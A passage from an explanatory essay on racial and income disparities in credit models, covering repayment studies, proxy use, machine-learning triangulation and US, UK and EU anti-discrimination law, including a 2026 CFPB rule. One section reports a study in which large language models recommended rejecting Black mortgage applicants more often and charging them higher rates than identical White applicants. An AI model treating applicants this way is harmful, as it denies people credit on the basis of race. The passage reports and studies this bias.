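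This pattern would appear if strict lenders demanded more of everyone on some unrecorded feature, such as savings, and Black applicants met the demand less often. Loan performance supports this explanation. Among 48 lenders of government-backed mortgages, the stricter ones had fewer delinquent loans, even after adjusting for recorded finances. But a lender that refuses more people also makes more close decisions, where bias could affect the outcome, so the correlation doesn't rule bias out.

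Prejudice in face-to-face dealings seems unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap was about 1.9 points wider at online lenders. Differences in service may explain part of it. Lenders often cited incomplete applications or information they couldn't verify as reasons for the unexplained refusals. In a separate survey of people who did get mortgages, Black borrowers were almost 10 points more likely than similar White borrowers to have redone paperwork because of delays.

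The study was designed to detect unequal treatment of applicants with the same finances, so it can't show whether the financial measures act as proxies. Researchers have to look at repayment to learn whether the credit score, for instance, reflects income or something else that differs between groups.

### How much of the repayment gap is income

In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit records for more than 25 million people to their census answers, which give self-reported race, and their tax returns, which give income. The credit score they use, VantageScore 4.0, excludes race, income, address and age. In 2020 it averaged 719 for White Americans and 621 for Black Americans. Past delinquencies (payments at least 90 days late) accounted for most of that gap.

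They then asked whether income explains the delinquencies. Among people aged 23 to 30 in 2008, White people were 37 percentage points more likely than Black people to have gone the previous four years without one. Moving up one percentile in income lowered the chance of a delinquency by about 0.35 points, and the average Black person was about 16 percentiles below the average White person. Income therefore accounts for

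0.35 × 16 ≈ 5.5 points

or 15% of the 37-point gap. Richer measures raise the share, though not by enough to close the gap.

| What Bakker and colleagues took into account | Share of the Black–White repayment gap explained |
|---|---|
| Average income, 2004–2008 | 15% |
| Every year's income decile, 2004–2008 | 19% |
| Income and wealth, for about 7,200 people | 33% |
| Income up to 2020 | 32% |
| Income from 2004 to 2020, with delinquency measured in 2016–2020 | 36% |

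Bakker and colleagues treat their estimates as upper bounds because people with high incomes tend to have other advantages that help them repay, and the estimates count the effects of those advantages as effects of income. But a young person's income over a few years is a noisy measure of their longer-run finances, and this noise makes income look less important than it is. That may be why using later income raises the share of the gap that income explains to about a third, which still leaves most of the gap unexplained.

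Even among people with incomes above $300,000 in each of the five years, the Black–White gap was 37 points. This group is small and unusual, though, because its members were in their twenties or younger for nearly all of that time.

These findings don't apply directly to lending. Most delinquencies at these ages were on phone, utility and medical bills rather than loans, and hardly any were on mortgages. Someone who disputes a phone bill may still pay a mortgage on time. Mortgage applicants are also a selected group. In Bhutta and colleagues' data, Black applicants' credit scores averaged about 40 points below White applicants', less than half the gap in the general population.

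### A residual group difference at the same credit score

Proxy use requires a difference between groups that remains after accounting for other factors. Bakker and colleagues found such a difference in delinquency among people with the same credit score. The table shows the share of people with a score of 650 in 2016 who had a delinquency in the next four years.

| Group | Delinquent by 2020 |
|---|---|
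| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |

Black people were about 30% more likely to fall behind on repayments than White people with the same score. Adding income to the score would not remove this gap. In the younger sample, average income explained only 10% of it.

Other studies have reached different conclusions about this pattern. VantageScore Solutions, the company behind the score, found no such difference in 2022, but it inferred race from ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result using ZIP codes, but found a difference when they used self-reported race. Blattner and Nelson found no such pattern among mortgage applicants, so the residual difference may be smaller in that group than in the general population.

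US consumer credit therefore looks more like the hidden-difference case than the income-only case, so models blind to race can predict more accurately by using proxies for it. The credit score is still more than a proxy for race, since people with higher scores tend to have fewer delinquencies within every racial group.

Bakker and colleagues trace part of the repayment difference to childhood. They compared people whose families had moved between counties at different ages. Those who had spent more of their childhood in a county where residents tend to repay were more reliable in repaying as adults. Childhood exposure accounted for about half of the repayment differences between hometowns, and adult income explained at most about a tenth of that effect. Moves after about age 25 made no difference. An adult's current address is therefore unlikely to cause missed payments, although it may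 still predict them because of who lives there.

### Testing a lender by its profits

Coots and colleagues examined one lender's profits for the effects of a residual group difference, using an idea from the economist Gary Becker. If a lender sets each interest rate according to the borrower's true risk, loans to every group should earn about the same. If one group's loans earn less than another's, the first group has been paying too little for its risk and the second too much.

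Their measure is the internal rate of return, the annual rate r at which a loan's repayments are worth exactly the amount lent:

amount lent = Σ payment in month t / (1 + r)^(t/12)

A $1,000 loan repaid with a single payment of $1,083 after a year returns 8.3%. Missed payments lower the return, and higher interest raises it. If the lender adjusts its prices to risk, comparing returns avoids the inframarginality problem that affects comparisons of default rates.

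| Borrowers | Annual return | Average interest rate | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 7.7% | 20.2% | 13.4% |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | 8.3% to 8.8% | 19.1% to 20.3% | 10.6% to 12.4% |
| Men | 8.3% | 19.7% | 11.8% |
| Women | 9.1% | 19.6% | 10.5% |

Black borrowers paid higher interest than White borrowers on average, but not by enough to cover their higher risk. Women defaulted less than men but paid almost the same interest.

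Coots and colleagues checked two innocent explanations for the differences in returns between groups. One was that the lender wanted lower returns from some borrowers, but its targets for Black borrowers and men were among the highest. The other was that some groups shopped around more and accepted only cheap offers, but the differences remained when Coots and colleagues estimated what returns would have been if every approved applicant had taken the first offer.

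Their preferred explanation is errors in the risk model. The blind model they rebuilt from the platform's features underestimated how often Black borrowers default and slightly overestimated how often women do. The platform's own model seems to have made the same errors, because among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men.

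Adding race and sex to the rebuilt model corrected the errors. It would also change who gets a loan.

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian applicants | About +1 point | Little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | Little change |

Excluding race thus helped Black applicants at this lender, just as excluding group membership helps group B in the hidden-difference case. Excluding sex hurt women. Adding race changed the results, which would not have happened if the platform's other features already predicted race perfectly. Any proxy use was therefore incomplete, but these results don't show how much there was. Measuring it would require comparing the blind model with one that has proxies removed, such as an averaged-out score.

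The test is also more informative about prices than about approvals. Coots and colleagues note that a lender could refuse minority applicants at random and price the remaining loans fairly, and profits would still look equal. They used inferred race and sex, which may have understated the differences. All the loans were three-year loans made in 2019, so borrowers were repaying them during the pandemic, when relief measures and job losses may have affected groups unevenly.

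The advantage that Coots and colleagues found for one minority group shouldn't be taken as a general rule. By contrast, Will Dobbie and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had found bias against immigrants and older people in British consumer lending, a result that Bakker and colleagues cite.

### Flexibility and triangulation

When lenders replace simple formulas with machine learning, approval gaps can change for two reasons, which Fuster and colleagues call flexibility and triangulation. Flexibility is a model's ability to capture complicated relations between permitted features and default. Triangulation, a form of proxy use, is its ability to infer an excluded characteristic, such as race, from combinations of the other features.

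Making a model more flexible can by itself create a gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a simple model estimates the same 8% risk for 1,000 applicants, half from group A and half from group B. A more flexible model estimates a 4% risk for 500 of them and a 12% risk for the rest, and these estimates are accurate for both groups. The lower-risk half includes 60% of A's applicants and 40% of B's. If the lender approves anyone with an estimated risk below 8.5%, it approves everyone under the simple model, but only 60% of A's applicants and 40% of B's under the flexible one.

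If the simple model's estimate had been 10% and had then been split into 6% and 14%, approval rates would have risen from zero to the same 60% for one group and 40% for the other. Both groups would have gained, but a 20-point gap would still have opened between them.

Better prediction spreads estimates out in this way as a rule. If the old estimate is the average of the new ones among people who shared it, then

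variance of new estimates = variance of old estimates + average variance of the new estimates among people with the same old estimate

The last term can't be negative. Extra spread helps some people and harms others, and how a group fares depends on how many of its members are helped and how many are harmed.

The spread of incomes also matters. Suppose everyone in group A earns 60, while half of group B earns 40 and half earns 80, so both groups average 60. Risk falls with income, but less steeply at higher incomes. The old model is a straight line fitted to equal numbers of people from each group.

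| Income | True risk | Straight-line estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16% | 15% |
| 60 | 8% | 9% |
| 80 | 4% | 3% |

With the cut-off at 8.5%, the straight-line model approves half of group B and nobody in group A. A flexible model that learns the curve approves all of A and still half of B. Its average estimate is 8% for A, down from 9%, and 10% for B, up from 9%. No feature has acted as a proxy for group, and the new estimates are exactly right.

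Fuster and colleagues tested which effect matters more in practice by predicting default on more than 9 million US mortgages with a logistic regression and a random forest, each with and without race. The accuracy the logistic regression gains from adding race gives a rough idea of how much a more flexible model could gain by triangulating race. In an early draft, they attributed 8% or less of the improvement in accuracy to triangulation and the rest to flexibility.

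Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning. In a simulated credit market, the switch widened the differences in interest rates between groups, mostly because the new models were more flexible. But it slightly reduced disparities in refusals, according to Bhutta and colleagues. The training data contained only mortgages that lenders had granted, so the results are less certain for people whom lenders used to refuse.

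### A small gain in accuracy can move many decisions

Triangulation could cause more than 8% of the approval gap, because accuracy is an average over all applicants, while the approval gap depends on which applicants cross the cut-off.

The hidden-difference case shows that a variable can add little accuracy and still have a large effect on approvals. A model with income and neighbourhood has a lower average squared error than giving everyone the same estimate, but neighbourhood supplies only about 7% of that reduction. Neighbourhood still widens the approval gap from 30 points to 48, because it moves 460 high-income residents of S over the cut-off. With a cut-off of 9.5%, the same gain in accuracy would change no decisions.

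When Coots and colleagues added race and sex to the blind model in their fintech audit, its AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667, a difference that may be due to chance. The same change would have lowered the approval rate for Black applicants by about 3 percentage points. A lender that drops a feature only if it adds little accuracy could therefore keep or drop an influential proxy more or less by chance.

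### What happens when a model loses income

If an approval gap arises mainly through income, one possible remedy is to remove income from the model. Boddupalli (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, tried this with 1,344,936 loans made through LendingClub between 2007 and 2018. The data don't record race or sex, so the groups are income bands: below $50,000, from $50,000 to $100,000, and above $100,000. Boddupalli measured recall, the share of eventual defaulters whom the model had flagged as risky.

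| Model | Recall, low income | Recall, high income | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 72.8% | 56.0% | 16.9 |
| Without income | 68.8% | 61.4% | 7.5 |
| Without income and interest rate | 62.8% | 59.2% | 3.6 |

Removing income from the models more than halved the gap, and removing the interest rate as well roughly halved what was left. LendingClub had charged high-income borrowers less, so the rate contained some information about income. Boddupalli links the remaining gap mainly to loan amount, which has a rank correlation of 0.48 with income, and to home ownership. The models also kept the debt-to-income ratio, so they all still had some information about income.

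The experiment is a good example of substitution, where other features supply the information an excluded feature would have provided. It is weaker evidence of unfairness. A low interest rate may simply reflect low risk, though Boddupalli describes the rate as carrying institutional bias. An accurate model would also produce a recall gap between income bands if income predicts default. In the income-only case, every estimate is correct, yet the lender flags every low-income person who would default and no high-income person who would, a gap of 100 percentage points. Because the experiment doesn't include the protected groups, its results can't show whether the same features would stand in for race.

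### Language models that are told an applicant's race

An experiment can hold income fixed, while studies of past lending have to adjust for it afterward. Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending* presents work by Donald Bowen and three co-authors, who took real loan applications and varied the applicant's race and credit score. The language models recommended rejecting Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates than otherwise identical White applicants. The researchers also found that these disparities can be eliminated.

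The experiment varied race itself and kept income the same within each pair of applications, so neither an income gap nor proxy use can explain this result. A conventional credit model gives weight to race or its proxies only if they help predict the defaults in its training data. A language model learns from text and may associate race with creditworthiness even where repayment doesn't differ between groups.

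A lender would not normally tell a language model an applicant's race, but an application may contain a name, an address or the name of a school. Varying those details while keeping the finances identical would directly test whether the model uses them as proxies for race. The same experiment on a conventional model would show how much an address affects the result, but not whether it matters because of race or for some other reason.

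## How the law treats the two kinds of disparity

Liability under US anti-discrimination law depends on why a lender adopted a practice and, under some statutes, on how the practice affects protected groups. The law does not classify approval gaps by whether they come from income or from a proxy.

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, even without hostility. A bank would break the law if it added race to its model only to improve predictions, or if it set separate cut-offs by race to close an approval gap. Deliberately using a stand-in for race, as in redlining, is also disparate treatment. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Its commentary on those rules (CFPB, 2014) still lets credit-scoring models use age, within limits, but no other protected attribute.

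Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms a protected group without sufficient justification. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma and certain test scores. The workers didn't have to prove that the employer meant to discriminate, because the requirements excluded far more Black than White workers and the employer couldn't show that they were related to job performance.

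### An income requirement at each step of an impact claim

An impact claim has three steps. First, the claimant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The lender must then show that the practice meets a legitimate business need. Even if the lender does, the claim can succeed if a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need about as well. In federal cases, the claimant usually has to identify the alternative.

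The first step is easy in the income-only case, because the income rule produces the whole approval gap.

An income requirement normally survives an impact claim because the lender can show a business need for it. Income predicts default, and US law requires mortgage lenders to consider an applicant's income or assets before deciding that the applicant can repay. Until 2026, the CFPB's commentary used an income requirement as its example of an impact claim. In that example, a minimum income for an overdraft might exclude more women and minority applicants, but it would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

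This defence covers a minimum only if it fits the risk. It would not protect the loan officers in the earlier example, who set the minimum too high out of habit.

A claimant would struggle to find an alternative in the income-only case, because the lender would lose money on average on every extra loan. If the existing income records are noisy, better records might be an alternative. In the hidden-difference case, the obvious alternative is to leave out neighbourhood, which would raise approvals in both groups but cut expected profit by 18%. Whether the simpler model meets the lender's needs "as well" depends on how much lost profit a court will tolerate, and US law has never set a figure.

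Some alternatives sacrifice much less accuracy. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, point out that many different models can often predict an outcome about equally well while affecting groups differently. They argue that lenders should have a duty to search for such models. In practice, it is difficult to agree on what counts as equally good. The online lender Upstart and the independent monitor of its model finished their work in 2024 without settling how much accuracy the company should give up.

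### Income a lender may not discount

Regulation B also restricts how a lender may count income, regardless of the effect on group approval rates. These restrictions, which the 2026 changes left in place, appear in the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*.

A lender may not discount or ignore income because it comes from part-time work, a pension, an annuity or another retirement benefit. It must count alimony and child support to the extent that they are likely to arrive consistently. It may consider the amount of any income and how likely it is to continue. But for all these sources, and for public assistance, it must judge reliability from the applicant's own circumstances rather than from group statistics. A lender may choose not to consider income at all.

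This rules out one form of the shrinkage towards the average described earlier. Suppose a lender counts $3,000 of monthly part-time pay as $2,400 because part-time earnings are more volatile on average. The discount is unlawful even if the lender is right about the average. The lender could lawfully apply the discount to an applicant whose own payslips show falling hours.

A model could learn the same discount without anyone noticing if it used income source as a feature and part-time workers had defaulted more often in the past. Since part-time workers are more often women, the restriction blocks one way a model might use a stand-in for sex.

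### The rule of April 2026

On 22 April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July (*Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, 2026, 91 Fed. Reg. 21,620). Under the new wording, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact. A neutral criterion is still unlawful if it functions as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to advantage or disadvantage people based on that characteristic.

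The same rule narrows special purpose credit programmes, which let lenders offer loans to groups that would otherwise probably not get them. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. A for-profit lender therefore can't use race to select low-income members of group B for such a programme.

The Bureau's main argument is based on the wording of the statutes. The Supreme Court has allowed impact claims where a statute refers to both motives and the consequences of actions. The employment statute covers acts that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the housing statute covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute forbids discrimination "on the basis of" the listed attributes and has no comparable phrase about effects.

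Lawyers at the National Consumer Law Center reject this reading. Their *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" in *Griggs* itself, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it expanded the credit act in 1976. A Senate report from that year stated that courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. The Bureau accepts that the report supports impact claims but gives the enacted text more weight.

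The most difficult precedent for the Bureau is *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that the lending section of the Fair Housing Act supports impact claims. That section closely resembles the credit act. It forbids lenders to "discriminate" because of race and other attributes, and has no phrase about effects. The Bureau replies that the Court explained this holding only briefly, and that a nearby exemption for property appraisers makes sense only if impact claims exist. The credit act has no such exemption. This difference is real, but the Bureau's reading gives very similar words opposite meanings in two statutes that often apply to the same mortgage.

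Both sides also claim support from the lower courts. Two federal appeals courts have accepted impact claims under the credit act, and two have assumed without deciding that such claims exist. The Bureau gives little weight to the first two rulings because neither analysed the statute's text.

The policy dispute is about what lenders do when they fear liability. The Bureau worries that lenders will adjust their decisions by race to avoid disparities, which could violate the Constitution, and will avoid new models that might widen access to credit. Opponents replied that the Bureau had given no example of lenders adjusting decisions by race. They also argued that disparate-impact claims matter most for automated models, where intent is hardest to prove. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. The Bureau responded that policy can't override the statute.

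### What the rule means for each mechanism

On the Bureau's reading, the income-only case does not violate the credit act, because income is a neutral criterion and nobody chose it to disadvantage group B. The lender doesn't have to show that its minimum income is related to risk, so the act no longer prohibits an excessive minimum that a lender keeps out of habit.

Unintended proxy use that arises from model fitting also falls outside the exception for proxies, which requires that a variable be intended as a proxy as well as function as one. In the hidden-difference case, neighbourhood functions as a proxy, but the model gave it weight because it improved the predictions.

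The law is less clear about a lender that discovers the proxy and keeps it. In constitutional cases, the Supreme Court has defined discriminatory purpose as acting because of an effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. The lender could argue that it wanted the extra profit and only tolerated the effect on B. But using neighbourhood adds that profit only because it indicates who probably belongs to B, so a court might conclude that the lender was deliberately using group membership.

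The Bureau left such questions of proof to the courts. It also declined to confirm that lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to test their own models. Under the credit act alone, a lender now has more to explain if it tests its model than if it doesn't.

The next table compares the likely results, assuming that the loan is a mortgage and so falls under both statutes.

| Practice | Credit act, on the Bureau's reading | Fair Housing Act |
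|---|---|---|
| Income rule that matches risk | Lawful | Disparity, but probably justified |
| Income minimum kept too high out of habit | Lawful | Probably unlawful |
| Neighbourhood weight from fitting, no intent | Lawful | Depends on the alternatives |
| Neighbourhood chosen to exclude group B | Unlawful | Unlawful |

### The lawsuits over the rule

In its *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B) Proposed Rule* (2025), the National Fair Housing Alliance urged the Bureau to keep the old regulation. The alliance sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., in May 2026. According to NCLC, the alliance argues in its complaint that the rule contradicts the statute, that the Bureau's cost-benefit analysis was inadequate, and that the acting director had no authority to issue the rule. The alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continued.

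On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed a second suit, in federal court in Massachusetts (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). They are challenging the removal of disparate impact, the limits on special purpose programmes and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the new suit as widening a legal battle that was still under way.

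Borrowers can also bring impact claims under the credit act without waiting for these cases. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), federal judges decide for themselves what a statute means, so a court could reject the Bureau's reading. Winning damages might still be difficult, because the act protects lenders that follow an official interpretation in good faith, even if a court later finds that interpretation wrong.

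### What housing law and the states still cover

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate-impact claims over loans to buy or improve a home and loans secured by one. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed repealing its disparate-impact regulation. Repeal would remove the department's guidance on how to prove a claim, but the claim itself rests on the Supreme Court's interpretation of the Act.

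Most credit cards, car loans and unsecured personal loans fall outside the housing act, and lenders generally don't record race for them. The Bureau's rule therefore removes impact claims mainly for loans whose disparities were already hardest to measure.

State law fills part of this gap. On 17 September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that federal and state civil rights protections, including those in lending, remain enforceable (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there.

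In 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general used the state's consumer protection powers to reach a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over an automated lending model. The model had used the average default rate at each applicant's college, which the attorney general said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Like neighbourhood, that feature describes other people rather than the applicant. Whether it acted as a proxy for race would depend on why it predicted default, but a disparate impact claim doesn't require settling that question.

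New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule on 15 December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. According to the association, as summarised in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026), state officials have named minimum income requirements among the practices the rule covers. The association also says that a claimant may rely on national, state or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and doesn't have to show that the gap is statistically significant. In housing and home lending, it says, the business must prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists.

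If that account is right, national earnings figures could be enough to show that a minimum income causes a disparity. The lender would then have to justify the minimum and rule out alternatives, which is hard when thousands of slightly different models are possible. The association argues that this pushes lenders towards decisions based on race, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on the case when Romero reported it.

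### Indirect discrimination in the UK and the EU

British law still has a general equivalent of disparate impact, called indirect discrimination. Under the Equality Act 2010, a lender may not apply a neutral criterion that puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. The lender has to prove this justification, and a court will consider whether the lender could have achieved the aim with less harm.

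The UK Supreme Court held in *Essop* (2017) that claimants don't have to explain why the disadvantage occurs. The case concerned a civil service test that older and minority candidates failed more often, for reasons nobody had identified. A claim based on an approval gap would therefore pass the first stage whether the gap came from income or from a proxy. The source of the gap would matter when the lender tried to justify its model, because it could defend income as a measure of ability to repay but would have more trouble defending the weight on neighbourhood in the hidden-difference case.

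EU directives apply a similar test to race and sex in the supply of goods and services. The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, requires lenders to base creditworthiness assessments on relevant information about a consumer's income, expenses and other finances. It forbids them to use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health in these assessments.

The EU AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct those biases, whereas most US consumer lenders are not allowed to collect data on race. The act as adopted in 2024 applies these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December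 2027 at the latest. The act sets no maximum gap in approval rates between groups, so whether a particular gap is unlawful still depends on discrimination law.

### When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

In European law, a business need generally can't justify direct discrimination, the counterpart of disparate treatment. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2023), in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that some automated proxy use is direct discrimination even if nobody intended it.

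Part of their argument rests on *James v Eastleigh* (1990), about a council that gave free swimming to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. The council had meant only to help pensioners, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because its criterion was tied to sex. By the same reasoning, an algorithm that has learned a perfect stand-in for group would also discriminate directly. In the earlier example where home language matches group exactly, a lender using language would then have no defence based on profit. Under the Bureau's 2026 rule, the same model would be lawful unless someone intended the result.

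Neighbourhood S is not a perfect stand-in, because 20% of its residents belong to A, but EU law offers another route to a finding of direct discrimination. In *CHEZ* (2015), the Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had mounted its meters at least six metres up in a mostly Roma district, and at eye level elsewhere. The court held that this was direct discrimination if the company had acted because most residents were Roma, and that it could otherwise be indirect discrimination. The shopkeeper who brought the complaint was not Roma, and was in a position comparable to that of high-income members of A who lose loans because they live in S.

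Using income is much harder to treat as direct discrimination, because income itself affects repayment. The European Commission drew this distinction for insurance after the Court of Justice banned pricing by sex. Its 2012 guidelines let insurers use features correlated with sex as long as they are risk factors in their own right. A car's engine size qualifies, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars. Applied to lending, this standard would allow the use of income in the income-only case but not the use of neighbourhood in the hidden-difference case.

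### Capping proxy power

A cap on proxy power would limit how well any variable in a model can predict group membership. A lender would have to drop or alter a variable that exceeded the limit, regardless of why the lender used it or whether its use was justified.

In the worked example, neighbourhood predicts an applicant's group correctly 80% of the time and income 65%. A 75% cap on this accuracy would therefore remove neighbourhood and keep income. It would change nothing in the income-only case and end most of the proxy use in the hidden-difference case.

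The result depends heavily on where the cap is set. In the version of the hidden-difference case where savings explain why the groups default at different rates, savings predict a person's group correctly 70% of the time. A cap of 68% would ban savings from the model, even though adding them would end the proxy use. A cap of 60% would ban income as well. Like Sharma's test, a cap on each variable would also miss combinations of weaker variables that together reveal a person's group.
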